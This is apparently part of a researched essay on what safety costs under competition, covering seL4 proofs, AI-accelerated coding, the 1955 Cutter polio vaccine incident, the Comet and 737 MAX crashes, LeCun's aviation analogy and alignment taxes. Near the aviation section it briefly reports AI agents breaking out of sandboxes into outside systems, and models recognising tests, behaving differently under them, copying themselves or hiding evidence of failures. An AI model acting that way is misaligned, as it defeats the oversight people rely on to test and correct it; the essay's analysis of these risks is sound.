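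The seL4 team wrote their main specification in about four person-months because they could say exactly what a kernel should do. Nobody can yet do that for a general AI model. A proof checker can't use a statement like "does what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test". Developers can prove that the software around a model keeps its files or network connections within set limits, which would be valuable, but that proof doesn't cover the model itself. Making proofs easier to produce won't align the model until someone can define alignment precisely enough.

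### Cheaper proof and faster code

For ordinary software, AI that makes proof easier could greatly reduce the extra work that safety requires. How the careful project then compares with the careless one also depends on how much easier coding becomes. If writing the code takes u person-years and proving it takes p, the careful project takes (u + p)/u times as much work as the careless one. For the first version of seL4, that ratio was 10.3. If AI cut both jobs to a tenth of the work, the ratio would still be 10.3, although the extra work would fall from 20.5 person-years to about two. If AI cut proof to a hundredth of the work and coding to a tenth, the ratio would drop to 1.9. By the stripping argument, a rival can always use the same AI and skip the proof. Skipping it would then save only a few weeks or months, but that could still matter, because competitors who also build faster may have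 shorter leads to protect.

AI has already made unverified code quicker to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, per active developer rose from 21.2 before the order to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers who had been there throughout increased their output by about as much, so new staff do not explain the rise. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, an AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

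The share of changes that developers later undid hardly moved, which is evidence that output can double without filling a program with obvious faults. It is weaker evidence about safety, because developers undo a change when they notice that something is wrong. If a change introduces a security hole that nobody has found, the hole stays in the program and the change counts as a success. And if the number of changes doubles while the share of bad ones stays the same, the number of bad changes doubles too.

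How often people notice faults depends partly on how closely they look. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured code review on a separate set of pull requests. For changes without traceable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half from their early 2024 level, for human and AI code alike. The fall doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, since cleaner code would need fewer comments, but it makes a steady revert rate less reassuring, at least if reviewers at He and colleagues' company behaved the same way.

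AI can also search finished code for holes, but fixing them is the slow part. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of security flaws that its models have found in open-source software and people have checked. By 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 of these flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the others may be recent, or patched without Anthropic's knowledge. But maintainers had become a major bottleneck by May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a news report on an earlier stage of the same work. Many maintainers are volunteers. They may want every hole closed, but somebody has to understand each report, check that the fix breaks nothing else and release it to users. An attacker with a similar AI model doesn't have to wait for them to finish.

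## The Cutter polio vaccine of 1955: a known recipe and a fatal batch

Nobody can prove a batch of vaccine safe the way the seL4 team proved their kernel correct for every input. A vaccine maker follows a process that ought to make the batch safe, then tests samples in case it did not. In April 1955 the US government licensed six companies to make Jonas Salk's new polio vaccine by the same recipe. Within two weeks, children given vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, were falling ill with polio.

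Polio is a viral disease that can paralyse or kill. Salk treated the virus with formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone but still prompted the body to make antibodies. Too much treatment would have stopped it from prompting antibodies, so a cautious maker couldn't simply leave the virus in formaldehyde for an extra month. Finding the right amount was harder than it first appeared, according to *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, an account of the vaccine's trial.

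Time magazine reported more than 400,000 inoculations in the 1954 trial and no cases of paralysis caused by the vaccine. On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis, who had analysed the results, declared on live television that the vaccine was safe and effective. Later that day Salk told an interviewer that there was no patent, and asked, "Could you patent the sun?" (AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026) recounts both scenes.) The government issued the six licences the same day.

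### Counting the victims

The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that the agency first heard of a paralysed child from Chicago on 25 April, and of five more cases from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General, who headed the agency, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors within an hour. By then about 400,000 people, most of them schoolchildren, had received Cutter's vaccine.

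Sources differ on how many people the vaccine harmed. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall) gave a provisional count of 204 cases, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths. Of the 204 people, 79 had been vaccinated, 105 were relatives of vaccinated people, and 20 had caught the virus in the wider community. Later accounts usually give 164 paralysed and 10 dead. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* (Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides these into 51 vaccinated children and 113 contacts, with five deaths in each group. *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) gives a round figure of 200 paralysed, plus 70,000 people who had mild polio.

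Estimates of how many people were exposed also vary, because not all of Cutter's vaccine was bad. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues count about 120,000 inadequately treated doses. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, add 100,000 people who lived with vaccinated children, for a total of at least 220,000 exposed.

The vaccine was almost certainly the cause. Within a month, 17 of every 100,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine had developed polio, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 of those who received another company's. In 43 of 55 paralysed patients with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb. Researchers had seen the same pattern in monkeys injected with live virus.

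The harm was also very uneven among Cutter's lots, the separately prepared batches it released for sale. Within a few months, the company had produced both harmless and deadly lots. Two lots accounted for 67 of the 98 cases that Langmuir and colleagues could trace to vaccine from school clinics. Those two caused about 152 cases per 100,000 injections, while 34,000 children received another lot without a single case. Time's *Cutter Verdict* reported the government's conclusion that 11 of the company's 17 lots had produced no more polio than one would expect by chance.

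### The line that did not stay straight

To make the vaccine, technicians grew the virus in cells from minced monkey kidneys for four to seven days, then spun and filtered the liquid to remove the cells (UPI, 1955). They added formaldehyde and kept the mixture at body temperature. UPI assured readers that this ruled out live virus if a company followed the instructions exactly.

That confidence came from a graph. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, explain the reasoning behind it. During the treatment, technicians took samples and measured how far they could dilute them before half a cubic centimetre (cc) infected only half of the test tubes of living tissue. This dilution is the titre. In a typical case it started at a million and fell to one after two and a half days. When Salk plotted the logarithm of the titre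 against time, the points lay on a straight line:

log₁₀(titre) = 6 − 2.4t, where t is the time in days.

Chemists often find such a line when every particle is equally exposed to the chemical. After two and a half days, ordinary samples contained too little live virus to measure, so Salk extended the line on paper. By the sixth day, the extended line had fallen to one infectious dose in 125 million cc. Salk wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as the line took to reach zero would guarantee "absolute safety".

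Cornfield and colleagues show what happens if specks of tissue shield a tiny fraction of the virus from the formaldehyde. The titre is then the sum of two parts, one that falls along the old line and one that doesn't fall at all:

titre = 10^(6 − 2.4t) + 10^(−2).

| Time in formaldehyde | Volume with one infectious dose, if the line stays straight | The same, with a shielded fraction |
|---|---|---|
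| 2.5 days | 0.5 cc | 0.5 cc |
| 6 days | 125 million cc | 50 cc |

The two cases looked the same for as long as anyone could measure. But by the sixth day the second vaccine would still contain one infectious dose for every fifty injections of 1 cc, the amount a child received each time, and leaving it in formaldehyde longer would not have helped.

The factories' results suggest that something like this happened. Cornfield and colleagues examined 104 single-virus components that one manufacturer had made for five successive lots of vaccine. Twelve still contained live virus when the treatment should have been complete. The researchers compared the early measurements for these twelve with those for 17 components that had passed. Nearly all the lines curved upwards, meaning the virus was dying more slowly than the straight line predicted. But the lines for the failed components curved no more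 than the others, so nobody could have identified them from the early measurements.

According to Offit, Salk soon realised that poor filtration had left cell debris in the vaccine, which kept formaldehyde from reaching some of the virus. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book, describes the substitution of glass filters at a critical step as a seemingly trivial change with enormous consequences. The official investigators in 1955 blamed inadequate treatment but could not find the exact reasons for it. Either way, the manufacturing standards came largely from Salk's experience of making experimental vaccine in his own laboratories, and a factory could depart from his conditions without anyone realising that the change mattered.

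### How a test misses live virus

Since the process could fail, the tests had to catch the failures. If a vaccine contains m live particles per litre, scattered at random, and a technician tests v litres, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

e^(−mv).

If the vaccine contains an average of one live particle in every ten litres, a one-litre sample will miss the virus with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A ten-litre sample will miss it 37% of the time. To bring the chance of a miss down to 5%, the technician has to test 30 litres, which is the rule of three with litres in place of jars. Tested vaccine can't be given to patients, so the test would use up 30,000 doses.

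At that level of contamination, one injection in 10,000 contains a live particle, so about 40 of 400,000 children would receive one. Not all of them would fall ill, since most polio infections are mild. But the formula overstates how well the test detects contamination, because it assumes that the particles never clump together and that the test always detects even a single particle in the sample.

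Cornfield and colleagues found that a maker's whole record is more informative than a test of one lot. If every lot from a factory contains one live particle per litre, a one-litre test will pass 37% of them, and those lots are as dangerous as the ones that fail. Failures are therefore evidence that the lots that passed may also be unsafe. A long run of passes is reassuring for the same reason. If 20 lots in a row pass a test of 4,500 cc each, and the level of contamination is steady, one can be about 99% confident that no more than 5 cc in every 100,000 contain live virus.

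### What the makers and the government knew

In April 1955 the government could not have made this calculation, because the companies' records covered only the lots they wanted to sell. According to Press's *Production of Vaccine* (1955), Surgeon General Leonard Scheele told doctors in June that manufacturers had not reported their discarded batches and the government had no hint of the difficulties. But the Public Health Service admitted in its own report that it had never asked for that information.

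In March 1954, two of the first six batches made for the vaccine trial failed the government laboratory's tests, and two more failed the makers' tests. The organisers delayed the trial by four weeks. Ten further batches then passed, and Salk gave factory-made vaccine to about 7,500 children without harm. An advisory committee concluded that any remaining risk was too small for a practical laboratory test to measure. This was probably true, but it did not address how much harm such a risk could do among millions of children.

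Each company knew about its own failed lots, but apparently nobody put the figures together until 5 May, when a government committee asked all six for their complete production history. Live virus had often survived beyond the point at which the treatment should have killed it. Dhawan and colleagues write that Swedish researchers, including Sven Gard, had already presented evidence that Salk's method was ineffective, and that Salk did not make the changes they proposed. Sweden went on to develop its own vaccine, but Axelsson (2012), in *The Cutter incident and the development of a Swedish polio vaccine, 1952-1957*, points out that it used imported American vaccine for its first campaign. The Swedes therefore did not think the American product could not be fixed.

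The most important check dropped in 1955 was the triple test. In the 1954 trial, no lot could be used until the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government's laboratory had each tested it. In 1955 the government released most lots after reading the manufacturer's paperwork. Its own laboratory completed tissue tests on only about half of them and monkey tests on six.

The success of the trial also made the other companies' vaccine look better tested than it was. Cutter had made vaccine for the trial that passed the tests, but the organisers used only vaccine from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to keep the product uniform. The trial was good evidence about those two companies' lots, but the licences covered six companies.

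The government had started reviewing vaccine lots early so that children could have the vaccine before the summer, when polio spread most. Commercial rivalry does not seem to explain the hurry, because the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the trial, had ordered up to 27 million cc in advance to keep five manufacturers in production.

Waiting would also have left some children paralysed. In upstate New York that summer and autumn, paralytic polio struck 20.9 of every 100,000 unvaccinated children aged six to ten, but only 4.0 of every 100,000 vaccinated ones. At the higher rate, about 94 of the 448,569 vaccinated children would have had paralytic polio, but only 18 did. The comparison is rough because the children were not assigned to the two groups at random, but it suggests that the vaccine prevented dozens of cases in upstate New York alone. People who wanted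 to protect children had good reasons to move quickly. Repeating the triple test on every lot would have taken some weeks, but would not have required them to give up the programme.

Cutter may not have been the only company to release live virus. Langmuir and colleagues strongly suspected one lot from Wyeth Laboratories, although repeated tests found no virus in it. Dhawan and colleagues count 37 cases linked to Wyeth and say that the report on them stayed confidential, but Langmuir made the suspicion public at a conference in November 1955.

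### New rules within a month

On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended that all polio vaccination stop while scientists inspected the factories. By 27 May the government had revised its requirements, with the support of all six companies. The companies now had to take samples more uniformly, run more tests at two critical points and test vaccine from the final containers. The government also assigned a scientist to each company's plant and decided to make its standards compulsory, since earlier ones had been only guides.

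Cornfield and colleagues describe the larger tests that followed, in which each of the three virus types had to pass two tests of 500 cc and the final mixture another of 1,500 cc. If a vaccine contained five live particles per litre, a single 500 cc test would miss them 8% of the time, and the full series would miss them less than once in 100,000 times. But at one particle per ten litres, even the 1,500 cc test would miss it about 86% of the time. The Public Health Service therefore wanted to rely mainly on tests during production. The committee that released new lots gave a plant's record of consistent results as much weight as the tests on the lot itself.

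Because of the delay, only 6.5 million children had received the vaccine by late summer, according to *Time*, instead of the 20 million planned. But by November, Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards. Rules like these supply what good intentions do not, by turning one firm's disaster into instructions for the others. They also protect a well-meaning company from being undercut, since its competitors have to run the same tests. But they cover only dangers that somebody has already discovered.

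### Not negligent, and still liable

Investigators found no sign that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. Treanor writes that the company followed all the available guidelines and released only lots that had passed the recommended tests. Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit* notes that Offit rejected the idea that one unscrupulous manager was to blame.

Anne Gottsdanker received Cutter's vaccine in Santa Barbara and lost the use of her right leg. Her family sued, and the case came to trial in November 1957 together with that of another child, James Phipps. According to the California District Court of Appeal's opinion in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the jury decided that Cutter was not negligent "either directly or by inference", meaning that it had not failed to take reasonable care. But the jury found the company liable for breach of an implied warranty, a promise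 that the law attaches to a sale even if the seller never states it. The vaccine had given children polio, so it was not fit for its purpose. The jury awarded the children $139,000 and their parents $8,300.

Cutter appealed, arguing, among other things, that it had sold nothing to the children. The court replied that a 1939 decision about a sandwich already allowed Californians to sue a manufacturer over bad food that somebody else had bought for them. It saw no reason to treat vaccines differently. Cutter also argued that such liability would slow the development of new drugs. The judges thought this argument might have merit if a vaccine had only failed to prevent a disease, but gave it little weight when the vaccine had caused one. They left any exemption to the legislature.

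This was the beginning of what Offit calls liability without fault for pharmaceutical companies. Negligence law requires a well-meaning maker to be as careful as current knowledge allows, and the jury believed that Cutter had been, but the warranty required a safe product however careful the maker was. One argument for this rule is that a company knows more about its factory than anyone else does, and having to pay for hidden faults gives it a reason to look for them, for instance by studying its discarded lots even when no regulator asks. Another is that the injured child doesn't have to bear the cost of a mistake that nobody could have been expected to foresee.

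### Leaving the business

A company can also avoid liability by stopping vaccine production. In *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, Offit argues that the ruling did far more harm than good. In *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*, Offit (2006) counts 26 American vaccine makers in 1957, 17 in 1980 and four large ones in 2004. Some had merged, but most had stopped making vaccines. Between 1998 and 2004, nine of the twelve vaccines recommended for all children were in severely short supply. If liability caused these shortages, a rule meant to protect children from unsafe vaccines left some children without vaccines they needed.

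The numbers alone do not establish that. The decline continued long after 1986, when Congress gave manufacturers protection from lawsuits, although Offit says many had left for good by then. Treanor accepts that liability played a part but also points to market economics and government funding. Offit, too, says companies would be keener to make vaccines if society spent more on prevention. He also complains that juries often misjudge whether a product caused an injury. That may well be true of other lawsuits, but in Cutter's case the evidence that the vaccine caused the injuries was very strong.

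Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. As Offit describes it, people who believe that a vaccine harmed them bring their claims to a panel of experts instead of a jury. If the panel accepts a claim, a fund pays compensation, and nobody has to prove that the maker was negligent. The money comes from a tax on every dose.

The awards in the Gottsdanker case show how much spreading the cost matters. The two families received $147,300 between them. If each of the 164 people usually counted as paralysed had received half that sum, the total would have been about $12 million, or $30 for each person injected with Cutter's vaccine. Spread across the 5.4 million people who had received any company's vaccine by late May 1955, it would have been a little over $2 each.

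A company can plan for a tax of that kind, so a well-meaning maker has less reason to abandon vaccines for fear of a single bad lot. But careful and careless makers pay the same tax on each dose, so the scheme gives them little financial reason to look for a fault that the required tests would miss. Safety therefore depends more on inspectors who ask to see the failed batches.

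## Jet airliners: safety reached by repeated correction

After the Cutter disaster, the US government responded to one company's failure with rules for all six vaccine makers. Commercial aviation has gone through the same cycle many times, and flying is now extremely safe. That record supports the strongest objection to treating safety as a separate and expensive job. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that engineers will make AI safe the way they made jet aircraft safe.

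### LeCun's argument

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun responded to Yudkowsky, who in LeCun's summary believes that a superintelligent system with one slight mistake in it would escape human control as soon as somebody turned it on. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests, putting a thousand people aboard and hoping that it didn't blow up. No competent engineer would do that. Airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, he said, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. Engineers have not begun this work for superintelligent AI because they don't yet have a good design for such a system.

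On this view, turbojets are like Yudkowsky's rockets, which are useless if they explode. Making a turbojet safe is part of making it work, so safety might take almost no extra effort.

LeCun also proposes a design that does not rely on trial and error. He would build fixed objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that violated them, and he thinks writing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But human laws leave a good deal to judges, while these objectives would have to be stated precisely enough for a machine. The same difficulty limits software proofs.

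LeCun still compares AI to jets. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if developers set proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). He added that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. In an interview earlier that month, he called recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His condition about proper standards matters a great deal, because aircraft makers did not set and enforce safety standards alone.

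### How safe flying became, and how slowly

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, uses the same comparison to reach a different conclusion in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, and notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took about 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold.

Other counts make flying look less safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes turboprops and gives one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers only larger Western-built jets, gives a 2025 rate of 0.09 per million, or about one in 11 million. Airbus left out the Air India Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people, the worst of that year, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Fatal accidents are so few that the rate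 depends heavily on which years and aircraft one counts.

The long-term trend is much clearer. MIT News and a later MIT News article give these worldwide figures from studies by Arnold Barnett and colleagues:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

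The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about 47 years. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take about 60 years, a little longer than Barak's figure. The two measures can differ because deaths per kilometre fall faster than deaths per boarding if flights get longer.

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's safety. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the total death toll higher, listing 645 fatal accidents between 1959 and 2025 that killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others. Not all of these deaths taught lessons, and better engineering could not have prevented every one. But the early jets were far more dangerous than later ones. The types that airlines no longer fly, including the Comet and the Boeing 707, had about three fatal crashes that destroyed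 the aircraft per million departures, compared with 0.52 for all jets since 1959.

### The Comet

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It flew high, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights, and engineers modified the aircraft to guard against fire and other suspected causes. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's permission to carry passengers.

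Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, suspected metal fatigue, in which repeated loading slowly opens a crack. They put a complete Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and destroyed the evidence. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including 1,221 real flights before the test. The two lost Comets had made only 1,290 and 900. The Royal Navy recovered much of the Elba wreckage from the seabed, and it also showed signs of fatigue at an opening in the cabin.

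De Havilland's engineers had put a section of the Comet's cabin through more than 15,000 cycles of pressure without a failure. But they had previously loaded the same section to about twice the normal pressure to check its strength. The public inquiry under Lord Cohen, which reported in February 1955, heard that this earlier test had probably stretched the metal at the points of greatest stress and made it more resistant to fatigue. Ordinary Comets had not been loaded to that pressure, so the section's survival proved little about them. The inquiry accepted that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice.

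LeCun is right that nobody put passengers on an untested jet. The Comet's makers tested it thoroughly by the standards of the day, but it took two more crashes to reveal what was wrong with the tests.

A redesigned Comet with a stronger cabin began transatlantic service in October 1958, three weeks before Boeing's 707. By then de Havilland had lost several years and most of its market. Boeing and other rivals could use the inquiry's findings without going through the crashes themselves.

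### Why the corrections worked

The Comet's failure was impossible to miss, and the harm was local. An airliner that breaks up kills the people aboard and perhaps some below, but it leaves wreckage, and the rest of the fleet can stay on the ground while investigators look for the cause. Metal also behaves in a test tank much as it does in flight.

Investigators then published their findings. Under international rules that date from 1951, their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for pilots and engineers to admit mistakes. But IATA has warned that delayed investigations hold back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

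Government authorities turn published causes into requirements through certification, the approval each type of aircraft needs before airlines may fly passengers in it. Like the vaccine rules of 1955, these requirements apply to careful and careless makers alike. Certification also covers risks that test flights cannot measure. By the rule of three, a maker would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, or about half a year of the world's jet traffic, to show that a new aircraft was as safe as IATA's recent average. Authorities therefore rely on engineering analysis, tests of parts, and experience with similar aircraft.

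Passengers and airlines create commercial pressure for safety by avoiding aircraft with a bad reputation, but this pressure is weakest where flying is already safe. At the recent accident rate reported by IATA, somebody who takes twenty flights a year for fifty years has about a one in 5,600 chance of ever being on a flight with a fatal accident. If the aircraft were five times as dangerous, the chance would be one in 1,120. Hardly any traveller could notice the difference from experience. Customers will avoid a jet that crashes often, so some of the safety work is part of the product, as LeCun argues. The rest has to be done by engineers and regulators who look for dangers that customers can't see.

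Designers have also had time to build the lessons into new aircraft. Airbus puts the ten-year average fatal accident rate of the newest generation of jets at 0.04 per million flights, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Computers on these newer jets keep pilots from flying outside safe limits. Airbus pioneered this technology in airliners and has an interest in promoting it, but the difference is large.

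### The 737 MAX

A different kind of software caused two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Those 346 deaths are nearly a third of the 1,115 deaths on board that Boeing counts from 2016 to 2025, excluding the Air India crash.

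The final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, traces the story back to competition between Boeing and Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that would burn much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but when American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order from Airbus in 2011, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, a design from the 1960s. This was quicker and cheaper, and pilots who already flew the 737 would need little retraining.

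The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It did so when a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing also made the software considerably more powerful during development, and it could push the nose down repeatedly.

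Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on a fraction q of flights. Software that relies on that sensor alone acts on a wrong reading on the same fraction of flights. Software that compares two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree acts on a wrong reading only if both fail in the same way. If the sensors fail independently, this happens on at most q² of flights. For example, a risk of one flight in 100,000 falls to one in ten billion. Real sensors can share a cause of failure, such as ice, so the true gain is smaller but still very large.

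On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had installed a second-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, while the captain repeatedly pulled it back up. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know it existed. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moves the tail. They landed safely but did not fully describe the problem in the log, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

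Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. House investigators found that Boeing did not give the simulator result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

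The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA could not afford enough specialists of its own. But those employees could want a safe aircraft and still lack the independence to insist on one. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about what MCAS did.

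A check comparing two sensors would have cost little to build, but it might have led to larger costs. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, the company might face more certification and training work if it presented MCAS as a new function. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The cost of the precaution was therefore mainly commercial, and leaving it out did not make the aircraft any less able to carry passengers. This is a clear exception to LeCun's idea that safety is part of making the product work.

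Correction was also slow. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond if the stabilizer in the tail moved on its own, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so two days after that. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and could act only once each time they showed the nose too high. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

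LeCun could fairly count this as an eventual success for correction. But it happened in an industry with six decades of jet experience, professional investigators and compulsory certification, so even those safeguards can weaken when a rival is ahead.

### How much of this applies to AI

Some AI failures are as visible as a crash, and developers have caught and corrected several, including one in 2026 when Anthropic's security tests reached real systems. Software developers can also fix problems faster than aircraft makers. A company that runs its model on its own computers can correct it for every user on the same day, and billions of queries a day give the company far more experience than airlines get from 35 million flights a year. If improvement depends more on the number of trials than on calendar time, AI could become a hundred times safer in less than sixty years.

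Barak expects future systems to resemble scaled-up versions of today's, so lessons from current models should carry over to some extent. Barak also agrees that as AI systems act more independently, they will need to be safe to be useful. But in a decade AI may advance as much as from bicycles to spaceships, which is faster than markets and institutions adapt. Known fixes can also spread slowly. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine, in 1996, and practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020.

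Barak's other reason is that safety is harder to measure for a general AI system than for an airline, which can check whether each flight landed safely. A general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can misuse or misapply intelligence, from false information to physical harm, and no single count covers them all. A developer may reduce one kind of failure without noticing that another has become more common.

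AI is also harder to test than an aircraft, because AI models regularly recognise tests and may behave differently during them, whereas observation doesn't change how metal fatigues. An AI system might also copy itself or hide evidence of its failures, which an aircraft can't do. The analogy with aircraft is therefore strongest for ordinary failures of AI products and weakest for a system that can deceive its testers, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

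AI also lacks aviation's tradition of independent investigation, and its developers often cannot trace why a model behaved as it did. LeCun himself has argued for openness, warning in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that researchers who don't publish can fool themselves because nobody outside checks their work. He was talking about scientific progress, but the same reasoning applies to claims that a product is safe.

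AI companies would also have to adopt aviation's compulsory approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. According to AFP's *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026), he wants layered safeguards equal to those of aviation and nuclear power. Strict rules helped make airliners safe, so someone who finds airliners reassuring can still want much stricter rules for AI.

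LeCun's claim that the 2026 incidents were preventable is also less reassuring than he suggests. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, but MCAS also did what Boeing had programmed it to do. Both 737 MAX crashes were preventable, as was the Comet's second. Safety depends on whether people prevent such failures while under pressure to move quickly.

### Choosing only the technologies that turned out well

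Critics of LeCun argue more generally that citing today's safe technologies is survivorship bias. In a 2023 public debate on AI, he recalled that people had once feared writing, the printing press and trains, all of which turned out to be acceptable. A list made up only of fears that proved wrong can't show how often such fears are wrong. His list leaves out passenger airships, for example. People who called them dangerous were right, and airlines stopped flying them.

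LeCun could answer that the turbojet argument is different because it describes how engineers made a dangerous machine safe, and early jets were too dangerous to be called an easy case. He could add that airships support him. When engineers could not make them safe enough, customers and companies abandoned them, so trial and correction still worked, in this case by taking an unsafe technology out of use.

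Trial and error works well where harm is quick and obvious. It worked less well for leaded petrol, which motorists began buying in the 1920s and which poisoned people slowly and invisibly. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Trial and error cannot help if the first serious failure is too large to recover from.

LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for smaller warnings to come first. At the Seoul event he said that AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. But people build AI by writing software, so fast progress there could speed up the rest. Even if the warnings come in time, somebody has to act on them. A 737 MAX crash that killed 189 people was such a warning, and the model stayed in service for another nineteen weeks.

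## Training language models to behave: what it has cost

If LeCun is right that safety is largely part of making a product work, developers should have to give up little to make an AI system behave well. Researchers can test this more directly on language models than on aircraft, because they can measure the same model before and after training it to behave. Whatever developers give up to get the well-behaved version is called the alignment tax. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Yudkowsky came up with the idea and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, popularised the term.

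### Three ways to pay

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that trained the InstructGPT models to follow instructions, separated three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is what customers lose when alignment makes a model worse at something they want. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and human feedback used to align the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a trained model to one aligned enough to release.

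Leike suggested expressing lost performance as the extra computing power needed to win it back. Suppose an aligned model can match the unaligned one only by writing two answers and keeping the better one. It then costs twice as much to run, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, the tax is 30%. (Leike puts this at 40%, which also counts the first answer.)

Such a tax is hardest on companies with rivals. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch from one language model to another. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses, and two less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. The products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not be the reason. Even a company with no rivals would have a reason to avoid the tax, since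 it loses revenue every day it holds back a model people would pay for.

### The first measurements
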